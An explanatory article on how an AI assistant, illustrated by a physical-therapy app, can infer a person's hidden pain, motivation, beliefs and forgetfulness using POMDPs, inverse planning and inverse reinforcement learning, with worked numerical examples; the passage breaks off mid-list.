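# How an AI assistant can infer and plan around a person's hidden motivation and pain

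## What can a helper not see, and how does it plan anyway?

A physical-therapy app guides a patient through daily exercises after a shoulder injury. It records which sessions the patient completes, how far the arm moves and whatever the patient types, but it does not directly record how much the shoulder hurts or how much the patient feels like exercising that day. Many AI assistants have similar gaps in what they record. For example, a language tutor does not record a student's boredom, and a writing tool does not record a writer's fatigue. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and human-computer interaction treat the assistant's job as planning under uncertainty. The assistant assigns probabilities to the facts it cannot observe, updates them as evidence comes in, and chooses actions that work well on average given those probabilities.

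Suppose the patient skips a session, and the only possible causes are pain and low motivation. The cause is a hidden state, a changing fact about the person that the assistant cannot observe, and the two causes call for opposite responses. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022) describes an app of this kind and lists prompts that might get a reluctant patient moving: a plan that makes starting easier, a multi-day streak that the patient loses by quitting, and graphs of progress so far. These prompts harm a patient with an inflamed joint, who would lose the streak by taking the day of rest that the joint needs. Pain calls for a lighter exercise, a day off or a call to the physiotherapist, but any of these gives a patient who is only unmotivated another reason to stop. Helping patients keep up their exercises matters because adherence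 is crucial to recovery from injuries such as fractures and strokes, according to *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025), a paper on robots that lead exercise sessions.

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between a patient who skips therapy because distant rewards count for little and one who skips it because the workout is extremely unpleasant. Its main model treats the unpleasantness as a negative reward that a badge or a cash payment can offset. That seems a fair account of tedium but is a poor one of an injured shoulder, because an attractive enough badge would get the patient exercising and leave the injury as it was. The assistant in the model gains reward when the patient recovers and loses reward when the patient quits or the assistant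 intervenes, with no separate penalty for hurting anyone.

### Goals, traits and states

The assistant usually knows the patient's goal, a working shoulder, because the patient downloaded the app to reach it. How steeply the patient discounts the future is a hidden trait, which is fixed or changes slowly. The patient's pain and motivation today are hidden states. All of these are inputs to the human model, the assistant's mathematical account of how a person's hidden states and traits produce their behavior.

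Published systems differ in what they treat as hidden from the helper. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats only traits as hidden, with one set of fixed parameters for what the person values and another for the person's biases. *Aura* (2026), a method for adapting a language model's replies to the user's emotions, treats only a state as hidden, which can be engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. *More Than Irrational* (2025) includes both a hidden cognitive state that changes from step to step and hidden, fixed limits on the person's thinking. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), on robots that work repeatedly with the same person, uses a fast-changing variable for the person's current strategy and a slow-changing one for longer-term beliefs.

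Nofshin and colleagues mostly treated what the assistant can't see as fixed traits, which are easier to learn than changing states. They avoided the harder mathematics below by assuming that no intervention has a delayed effect on the person. They then tested this simplification in simulation by letting one parameter at a time fluctuate at every step, as it might with mood. The assistant did worst when the burden of exercising fluctuated. With small fluctuations in burden, its average reward in the sixth episode was −14.5, against −7.8 when the discount factor fluctuated instead. Even an oracle policy, their benchmark for the best possible help, did worse when burden fluctuated. They recommend giving the assistant information that predicts burden, such as mood, and pain would be an obvious candidate too.

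### Planning when the state is visible

Start with the easy case, in which the app can read pain and motivation directly. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in (here, pain or low motivation);
- A, the set of actions (encourage the patient, or ease the programme);
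- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward of action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much a reward one step later is worth now. It does a lot of work in models of motivation. Shin and colleagues give a far-sighted patient a γ of 0.9, a myopic one a γ of 0.1, and put the value of recovery at 10. If recovery lies five steps away and nothing goes wrong in between, it is worth about 5.9 today to the first patient and 0.0001 to the second. Any discomfort at all outweighs the second figure. (That γ belongs to the patient. The assistant plans with a discount factor of its own, which can be much higher.)

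A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy follows from an equation for the value of each state:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states that action is likely to lead to. Computers solve such equations quickly. If the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most K, planning takes on the order of K⁴ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026). For the app, the solution would be a table with two rows.

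### Belief, and how evidence moves it

The real app has no such reading, so the description needs two more parts: a set Ω of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), with a discount factor, defines a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This model treats the patient as part of the world. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only while the person keeps responding to the same situation in the same way. If the person also adapts to the assistant, a model with two decision-makers is needed, such as an assistance game.

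Because the assistant can't observe the state directly, it works from a belief, which is its probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. With two possible causes, the belief is a single number b, the probability of pain. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the full log of past actions and observations would add nothing to it. The app could therefore plan just as well without that log.

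Each update has two steps. The prediction step pushes the old belief through the transition probabilities, to allow for what may have changed since the last look. The correction step applies Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each state by how likely that state made the new observation, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Together they read

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

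where the sum is the prediction, the factor in front of it is the correction, and the denominator does the rescaling.

Suppose the app has already made its prediction for today, giving b = 0.5, and the patient then skips the session. If pain and low motivation make skipping equally likely, Bayes' rule multiplies b and 1 − b by the same number, so b is still 0.5 after rescaling. The skip is worrying, but it provides no information about the cause, and neither would a second skip.

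Later the patient lifts the arm in front of the phone's camera and winces. Say that a wince appears with probability 0.6 when pain is the cause and 0.2 when low motivation is. Then

b = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The three-to-one ratio of the two likelihoods moved the belief. Even if winces were rare under both causes, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, for example, a single wince would raise the belief to 0.75.

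Now a night passes. Pain persists with probability 0.8, and it replaces low motivation with probability 0.1. The prediction for tomorrow is

b = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625

The app's belief that the person is in pain has fallen overnight, although the app has observed nothing new. If tomorrow's movement check brings another wince, the belief rises to about 0.83; if it brings none, the belief falls to about 0.45. If no evidence arrives for many days, the belief drifts towards one third, whatever it was before, because at that level pain is as likely to have faded overnight as to have set in. The belief drifts because pain is a state, which can change. If the wince had been evidence of a permanent trait, the belief would have stayed at 0.75 until new evidence arrived.

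All these numbers are invented. The updating rule is exact only if they are right, and a real app would find accurate ones hard to get. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* used 33 healthcare practitioners as stand-ins for patients because data on patients' behaviour was so scarce, and built its patient model from those sessions.

### Choosing an action from a belief

Kaelbling and colleagues warn that treating the likelier cause is not sufficient in general. Suppose encouragement is worth 4 if the patient lacks motivation and −4 if the patient is in pain, since it may aggravate the injury. Easing the programme is worth 2 under pain and 0 under low motivation. If b is the probability of pain, then looking one step ahead, encouragement has an expected value of 4 − 8b and easing has 2b. The two are equal at b = 0.4, so the app should encourage below that and ease off above it.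 When b is between 0.4 and 0.5, it should therefore ease off even though low motivation is likelier.

On the second day, no wince appeared and the belief fell to 0.45, making low motivation the likelier cause. Easing is still the better choice, worth about 0.91 compared with about 0.36 for encouragement, because pushing an injured patient is much worse than resting a healthy one. A rule that acted on the likelier cause would wrongly choose encouragement whenever the belief lay between 0.4 and 0.5.

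The value of the better action follows the upper edge of the two lines. It is 4 when the app is certain of low motivation, 2 when it is certain of pain, and only 0.8 where the lines cross and the app is least sure what to do. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that when a finite number of decisions remain, the best achievable value always has this shape, made of flat pieces and sagging in the middle. Because of the sag, evidence about the person's state can raise the expected value of the app's choice, and decision theorists call this gain the value of information. A POMDP needs no special category of action for gathering evidence, since every action can both change the state and reveal something about it.

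The number of possible plans grows very quickly as the app looks further ahead. A plan for several days must specify what to do after each thing the app might observe. With two actions and two possible observations (a wince or none), there are 2 plans for one day. For two days there are 8, because each consists of a first action and a one-day plan for each observation. Three days give 128 plans, four give 32,768 and five give more than two billion. Kaelbling and colleagues note that most plans are usually worse than some other plan at every belief, so an algorithm can discard them, but this doesn't solve the problem in the worst case. The POMDP can also be validly turned into an MDP whose states are beliefs, but this doesn't help much. A belief can be any point on a continuous scale, and with many hidden states, a grid fine enough to cover all the beliefs becomes exponentially large.

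When some facts are hidden, planning exactly over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. No one knows a fast algorithm for any problem that hard. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) recounts that planning over infinitely many steps is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

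In practice, solvers approximate. Some compute values only at a sample of beliefs the assistant could reach, and others simulate possible futures from the current belief. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) treats the user's engagement with an assistant as the hidden state, a number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into 20 levels and searches forward from the current belief. In the model, engagement drops by 30% each time the assistant gives correct advice the user did not need, and recovers when advice prevents an error. The approximate policy withheld advice on familiar tasks. Over a simulated run of 100 decisions, it yielded 91% correct choices, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. No real users took part, so the result helps evaluate the method but provides little evidence about how engagement behaves in people.

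Dobson and colleagues show that an algorithm can find a plan arbitrarily close to the best one in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The result requires that some rule for guessing the hidden state from the current observation alone be right with at least a fixed probability, whatever that state is. The therapy example easily meets this condition. Reading a wince as pain and its absence as low motivation is right at least 60% of the time under either cause, and even a coin toss is right half the time. But a blind guess among twenty hidden states is right only one time in twenty, and the running time climbs steeply as that probability falls. A model of the patient with more hidden states therefore needs more informative observations, or the guarantee becomes too weak to use.

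### When only the goal is hidden

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström addressed the general problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which treats a controller that must act on a random process without fully observing its state. Operations researchers developed the theory, with examples such as machine maintenance. Kaelbling and colleagues did much to bring it into artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot lost in an office building.

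In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues made the hidden variable a person's goal instead of the robot's location. They later called the model a hidden-goal MDP. At the start of an episode, the person picks a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it until the end. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal, so its belief is a probability distribution over the list.

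In the worst case, this is no easier than a full POMDP, though it looks far easier. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. This holds even when every action has a certain outcome, because the person's behaviour can supply the randomness that makes POMDPs hard. Their proof encodes a logical formula as an episode in which the assistant sets some of the variables, the person sets the others by coin toss, and the hidden goal is the clause that must come out true. They call the construction pathological. The person's actions in it reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas someone who walks towards the kitchen reveals a good deal about theirs.

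Simple methods therefore do well on ordinary tasks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), 12 graduate students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch objects while an assistant opened doors for them. The better of two short-sighted rules saved about 55% of the students' actions. The researchers estimated that opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and that an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

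Fern and Tadepalli proved a guarantee for a restricted case. If the person is competent alone, always accepts useful help, and loses nothing by ignoring other offers, the helper can simply offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each refusal at least halves the total probability, by the original odds, of the goals that remain. The expected number of refusals is therefore at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures the initial uncertainty in bits. One of the 2014 tests used 226 folders; if all were equally likely, the expected number of refusals would be less than eight.

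The therapy app meets none of those conditions. Its patient does not do the exercises when left alone, may ignore good advice, and can be injured by bad advice. The app's hidden quantity also changes overnight, while the hidden-goal model needs one that stays fixed for the whole episode. Even goals sometimes changed. Fern and colleagues assigned each participant a goal in the 2006 experiments because people in their earlier informal studies had changed their minds halfway through.

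## How is motivation inferred from what people do?

To update its belief about a patient's motivation, the therapy app needs to know how likely a motivated patient would be to complete a session, and how likely an unmotivated one would be. Researchers could estimate these likelihoods by recording many patients and counting, but only if someone already knew how motivated each patient was. More often, they calculate the likelihoods by assuming that people tend to do what serves their goals. The app can then work out what each kind of patient would probably do and check which kind the actual patient resembles. This method is called inverse planning because it reverses planning, working back from actions to goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision, which works back from an image to the scene behind it.

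### From actions back to motives

The app first lists the candidate motives and gives each a prior probability. It then plans on the person's behalf under each candidate in turn, which yields a probability for every action the person might take. Last, it weighs the candidates by Bayes' rule:

P(motive | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | motive, situation) × P(motive | situation)

Most of the assumptions sit in the planning step. If the app assumed that people always take the best action, a single odd choice would rule out a motive for good. The usual remedy is to assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing better actions more often but not always:

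P(a | s, m) = exp(β Qₘ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Qₘ(s, a′))

Here Qₘ(s, a) is what a person with motive m can expect to gain, now and later, by taking action a in state s, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the motive, so behaviour gives no information about the motive. As β grows, the person becomes nearly certain to take the best action for their motive.

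Suppose exercising is worth 1 more than skipping to a motivated patient and 1 less to an unmotivated one. With β = 1, the motivated patient completes a session with probability 0.73 and the unmotivated one with probability 0.27. Each completed session multiplies the odds that the patient is motivated by about 2.7, so two sessions raise the assistant's belief in motivation from 0.5 to about 0.88. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, so two sessions raise the belief only to about 0.55, and reaching 0.88 would take twenty in a row. A skip divides the odds by the same factor, so with β = 1 the belief also ends at about 0.88 for a patient who completes six sessions and skips four.

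The formula uses only the product of β and the values, so a patient who cares twice as much looks just like one who is twice as consistent. (This is a mild case of a general problem, since there are proofs that behaviour alone can't single out a person's motives.)

When exercising is harder, completing a session is stronger evidence of motivation and skipping one is weaker evidence against it. Suppose the patient is travelling, which lowers the utility of exercising by 3 for either kind of patient. With β = 1, completing one session now raises the belief from 0.5 to about 0.87, compared with 0.73 on an ordinary day. Skipping lowers it only to about 0.47, compared with 0.27. Pain also makes exercising harder, so an app that doesn't know the shoulder hurts will treat a skip on a painful day as an ordinary skip and lower its estimate of the patient's motivation too much.

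The candidates here are two levels of a single motive. When the candidates are complete reward functions, researchers call the method Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The reasoning is the same, but the computer has to solve a planning problem for each reward function, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

A more serious worry is that people's mistakes often have a pattern, which β does not capture. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which describes a system that infers goals from situations described in words, uses the Boltzmann formula but notes that it covers only non-systematic departures from the best action.

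In the 2009 experiments, sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a small maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the alien keeps one goal correlated with the average ratings at 0.82, and a model in which it can change goals reached 0.97. The fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the other, because it could account for detours only by treating the alien as erratic. Similarly, an app that assumed constant motivation would settle on a low β for a patient whose motivation comes and goes, and would learn little from anything the patient did.

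In that experiment, though, people's ratings also had a correlation of 0.96 with a crude rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the alien last moved towards. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning. In a second experiment, people judged the alien's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, and the rule did nearly as well as the changing-goal model (0.91 compared with 0.95). A third experiment showed 23 people some of the alien's past routes and asked which way it would go from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 for a model with intermediate goals, but only 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule.

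### Wanting and believing

What a person does depends on their beliefs as well as their desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book only a little but wrongly think the library is open, or he may be almost sure it is closed but need the book so badly that he goes anyway. An observer who doesn't know what Harold believed may not be able to tell from the walk how much he wants the book.

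Their model infers desires and beliefs together. Here the person faces a POMDP, rather than the assistant. The model's observer considers many combinations of desires and initial beliefs, and for each one calculates how the person would update those beliefs along the way and what they would then do.

The test used animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation the student sees the Korean truck, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears. The model infers the same, because no other combination of desires and beliefs would justify the detour. Each step subtracts 1 from the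 student's total reward, and each truck's reward can take seven values from −20 to 100, so the model measures how much the student wants a lunch by how far they would walk for it.

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed. Across 54 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The researchers excluded another 24 scenarios, which stopped partway along the path, because many participants had found them confusing. When the model assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs, so leaving out false beliefs made the inferences about desires worse too.

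*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports similar figures for 73 scenarios, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. This appears to be a fuller analysis of the same ratings, not a replication. If the model assumes that walking takes the student no effort, the fit falls to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A set of simple movement cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77) but the desire ratings much less well (0.62). In a new experiment, people inferred the locations of three hidden food carts from the student's path, and the fit was 0.91 for the full model and 0.61 for the cues.

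These correlations are impressive, but they measure how closely the model's answers match those of onlookers. The student is a drawing, so there are no real desires to check the answers against. Onlookers can mistake pain for laziness, and a model that matched them perfectly would make the same mistake.

Beliefs matter for the therapy app much as they do for Harold. Suppose the effort of a session has a value of −1 to the patient and its contribution to recovery has a value of 2. Exercising is then worth 1 more than skipping, as it was for the motivated patient above. Now suppose the patient wants recovery just as much but thinks that shoulders heal through rest and that exercise does nothing. To this patient, exercising seems worth 1 less than skipping, the same as for the unmotivated patient. An app that assumed the patient's beliefs were correct would infer low motivation and offer a streak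 or a badge, when the patient needs an explanation from the physiotherapist.

### People who plan badly

Even someone with the right goal and the right beliefs can fail to work out how to reach that goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes as flaws in planning rather than in action. The person in the model searches imperfectly for a route to the goal, thinking ahead only up to a randomly drawn limit. They then follow the resulting partial plan, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

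A maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems shows the difference. In one case, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. A method that assumes competent planning has trouble inferring this goal, because opening that door was a poor way to get the blue gem. But if the agent didn't think far enough ahead, opening the door is good evidence that it wanted the blue gem.

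To infer the goal, the algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end or departs from it, then gives more weight to the guesses that match what the agent did. It doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the gem maze, setup took about 3 seconds, compared with 3,326 seconds for a standard version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

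The algorithm ranked the gem the agent was after first in 74% of cases by the time the agent was three quarters of the way through its route. The standard method never did better than chance (33%), largely because its planning calculations had not finished. A version of the standard method that was shown the routes beforehand reached 80%, so the algorithm's advantage is more in computing time than in accuracy. On a much smaller taxi problem, the standard method did better, with 92% compared to the algorithm's 67%.

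Eight people also judged the agent's goal in ten mazes, six of which involved detours or failures. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of the better-informed standard method. On a route where the agent turned back for a second key, the standard method kept assigning the highest probability to the wrong gem. It assumes that people make random errors when they act, which makes it fairly likely that someone will undo a step for no reason, so the turn was only weak evidence about the goal.

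A small test on routes that real people produced is more relevant to an assistant. Five people made 30 routes each. Three quarters of the way through a route, the algorithm picked the right goal 79% of the time when the goal was one of three gems, and 73% of the time when it was one of five words that people were spelling with blocks. Unlike the food-truck ratings, this test checks the inferences against people's actual goals, though with very few people and very tidy tasks.

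In these experiments, motivation means which goal the person has. The model's "persistence" parameter sets how long the person keeps thinking, not how much they want the result. A patient who leaves the shoulder exercises until late evening and is then too tired to do them has planned badly but may still very much want the shoulder to heal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against treating failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it.

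*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes the limitation of a fixed list of goals by using the person's actions to generate candidates, which the algorithm then weighs in the usual way. For instance, if someone spelling with blocks puts "i" on top of "n", the method adds "pink" to the list. An app would need a similar method to consider reasons for skipping that its designers hadn't thought of.

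### People who are wrong about how things work

Harold was wrong about the state of the library. People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do, like the patient who believes rest will help. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats a person's poor performance as what would be good performance if the world worked the way the person thinks it does.

The method begins with tasks where the assistant already knows what the person wants. It looks for the imagined rules that would best explain the person's actions, using the Boltzmann formula with values calculated from those rules. The assistant can then use the rules to interpret the person's actions on tasks where it doesn't know the goal. The first stage needs more than one task because any moves towards a single target, however clumsy, would fit a belief that every action leads straight there.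 With several targets, the same imagined rules must explain all the attempts, which excludes that belief.

In a simulation on a grid of 49 squares, the user had the controls mixed up and would, for example, press "left" and move down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the user understood the controls, so it inferred the wrong rewards. It inferred accurate rewards when it was given the user's mistaken beliefs about the controls, which the new method had learned. A rival method that tried to learn the rewards and the false beliefs together did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Learning the beliefs first requires situations where the person's goal is known, and a therapy app has few occasions when it can be sure what the patient wants.

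Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the rules that best explained their play described a slower game than the real one. An assistant used these rules to infer where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. With its help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

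The researchers take this as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The researchers had no independent measure of the players' beliefs.

The method represents what a person wants as a reward function in the grid simulation and as the next position the player is aiming for in the game. Neither captures how hard someone is willing to try. The method does let a therapy app interpret failure differently, by treating a patient who trusts in rest as someone trying to recover in a way that doesn't work.

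### People who forget

Forgetting may be the easiest of these failings to mistake for lack of interest. If a patient completes four sessions out of ten, an app that treats every skip as a choice lowers its probability that the patient is motivated from 0.5 to about 0.12, using β = 1 and the earlier values. If the app instead assumes that any patient, motivated or not, forgets half of the sessions and makes a choice only about the rest, the same record raises that probability to about 0.89. Forgetting now explains most of the skips, and an unmotivated patient would be unlikely to complete four sessions.

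That calculation takes the rate of forgetting as given. *More Than Irrational* describes a way to learn it while watching a person act. The person in the model remembers a list of past observations, some of which decay, and draws correct conclusions from whatever is left. Because an old memory can vanish at any time, the person's belief has to be recalculated from everything they still remember, rather than updated one step at a time as the app's was.

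The hidden trait here is how fast the person forgets, and the hidden state is what the person remembers now. The assistant infers both with a nested particle filter, which represents each uncertain quantity by a set of weighted guesses:

1. For each candidate rate of forgetting, keep a set of simulated memories, each one a version of what the person might remember.
2. When the person sees something new, add it to every simulated memory, then let each memory decay at its candidate rate.
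3. Work out what the person would believe on the basis of each memory, and how likely that belief makes the action the person actually took.
4. Give more weight to the memories and rates that made the action likely, and repeat at the next step.

An exact calculation would have to consider every possible memory, and the number of these grows very quickly over time. The researchers instead work out in advance how people with each rate of forgetting would behave, which makes the calculation fast.

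In one test of the method, simulated users moved through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so users have to look at it and remember it on the way up. Users with perfect memory looked once and went to the correct arm. Those with a 40% chance of losing each memory at every step looked for longer, and those with a 70% chance sometimes went back to look again. Users who forgot immediately never visited the room and picked an arm at random. Looking wouldn't have helped them, but an observer who assumed they had a normal memory would take their not looking as a sign that they didn't care about the reward.

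Each user had one of eleven possible rates of forgetting, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. By step 45, 90% of the initial error was gone, and after 100 steps the assistant's average estimate was within about 0.01 of the true rate. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant's estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because both rates produce similar behaviour.

The researchers then let the assistant do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone when their forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower, and to give more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful users. At rates of 0.9 or higher, it relied more on suggesting moves, since these users would probably forget a reminder at once. However, the simulated users always believed the reminders and followed suggested moves whenever they were unsure enough,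 and real patients may not do either.

The simulated users also forgot exactly as the assistant expected, and the assistant knew their goal and how much they valued it. Motivation was therefore fixed from the start, whereas Nofshin and colleagues let it vary through the discount factor in their model of a patient moving step by step towards recovery. The therapy app would have to infer both motivation and forgetting from the same skipped sessions. A patient with a good memory who is losing interest could leave much the same record as one who is keen but forgetful.

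## Why can behaviour alone not settle what moves a person?

Suppose a patient's goal is three steps away, and today's session takes effort equivalent to losing 2 units of value. An impatient patient with a discount factor of 0.5 values the goal at 10, so it is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 today. A lukewarm patient with a discount factor of 0.9 values the goal at only 2, so it is worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46 today. Both results are below 2, so both patients skip the session. The app records the same skip for each, and will keep doing so as long as the goal stays three steps away.

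If the goal is only one step away, it is worth 5 today to the impatient patient, who exercises, and 1.8 to the lukewarm patient, who still skips. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same two explanations for people who avoid their own goals, and notes that observations from several situations can help distinguish them.

A patient's behaviour may not fully separate how impatient they are from how much they value a goal. Suppose an app sees a patient exercise when the goal is one step away and skip when it is three steps away. If the discount factor is 0.5, which means strong impatience, the patient could value the goal at anything between 4 and 16. If it is 0.9, the value must lie between about 2.2 and 2.7. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but they call for different help, since nearer milestones motivate an impatient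 person much more.

### Different people, same behaviour

*Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) maps this kind of ambiguity for two traits, the discount factor and confidence. Confidence is the patient's own estimate of the probability that an action will have its intended result. The map shows what a patient would do for each combination of the two traits, and each region where the behaviour is the same is a "user type". Watching a patient can therefore reveal their user type, but not their exact discount factor or confidence.

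The app can learn different things from different choices. One map represents a choice between a small reward close by, such as the time saved by skipping a session, and a large one further off, such as a healed ankle. Behaviour on this map changes with the discount factor but hardly at all with confidence, so the app could recognise a short-sighted patient but generally not one who lacks confidence. Another map represents a choice of how hard to train, where intense training speeds up recovery but risks a new injury. Confidence changes behaviour on this map, but only at one end of the range of discount factors.

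A third map represents a choice between a short route to recovery that carries a penalty and a longer one that doesn't. As the discount factor rises, behaviour changes and then changes back, so the most short-sighted and most far-sighted patients make the same choice. An app that assumed behaviour changes in only one direction as patients become more far-sighted would mistake one group for the other.

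The patients on these maps are simulated, plan perfectly given their own beliefs and preferences, and all have the same reward function. If the value of the goal could also vary, as in the opening calculation, each behaviour would have even more possible explanations. Still, Ankile and colleagues point out that an app can use a map without knowing exactly where the patient falls on it. On the map with the healed ankle, trying to change the discount factor is a better first step than trying to build confidence, because it is more likely to change what the patient does.

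### What choices reveal when the planning is known

Economists have studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. They assume that each action brings a small random gain or loss that the person feels but the observer can't see. If these gains and losses follow a suitable distribution, the person looks Boltzmann-rational to the observer. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and a standard one in inverse reinforcement learning predict the same choices, so results in one field carry over to the other.

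The most important of these results, by the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), is about an observer who knows nearly everything. The observer knows the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities T and how often the person takes each action in each state. Even so, two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same choices whenever some function Φ of the state satisfies

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′)

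and only then. It is easy to see why such a difference has no effect on behaviour. It raises the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), because the subtracted term cancels the extra value of whatever state comes next. Choices depend only on how the actions in a state compare with one another, so they stay the same. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With ten states and two actions there are twenty rewards to find, but the choices supply only ten independent probabilities, and Φ accounts for the missing ten.

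The missing term can be the whole difference between pain and low motivation. Suppose that exercising brings recovery by the next day with probability 0.5, skipping changes nothing, recovery is permanent and the discount factor is 0.9. For a comfortable patient, a session has a utility of −1 and each recovered day has a utility of 1. For a patient in pain, these values are −5.5 and 2. The patient in pain therefore gains an extra 1 a day from recovery, for ever, which is worth 10 on the day of recovery. A session today gives an even chance of that gain tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 now and exactly offsets the session's extra disutility. The two patients therefore behave identically, although exercise hurts the second much more and the second wants recovery twice as much.

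The table gives the probability that each patient exercises on a given day while still injured, with the rationality parameter set to 1.

| What the app changes | Comfortable patient | Patient in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 53% |
| Adds a badge worth 1 per session to either patient | 60% | 60% |
| Makes the session half as unpleasant | 56% | 70% |
| Finds an exercise that works with probability 0.8 | 56% | 68% |

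The app can't tell which of the two patients it has by awarding badges, however long it continues, because a badge adds the same amount to both reward functions. For the same reason, the app can predict a badge's effect without knowing which patient it has, though it can't do this for an easier session.

In their August 2026 review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust explain that choices do not determine rewards, beliefs and discounting without further restrictions. For example, a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes each action always fits perfectly, which amounts to saying that people want whatever they do. But they also cite proofs that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits. It therefore makes sense to work out what an app needs to predict before asking whether it can find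 the patient's true rewards.

The economists' usual remedy is an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, at a known price. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference in value between the two actions.
2. The anchor's known reward, together with how often the person chooses it, gives the value of every state.
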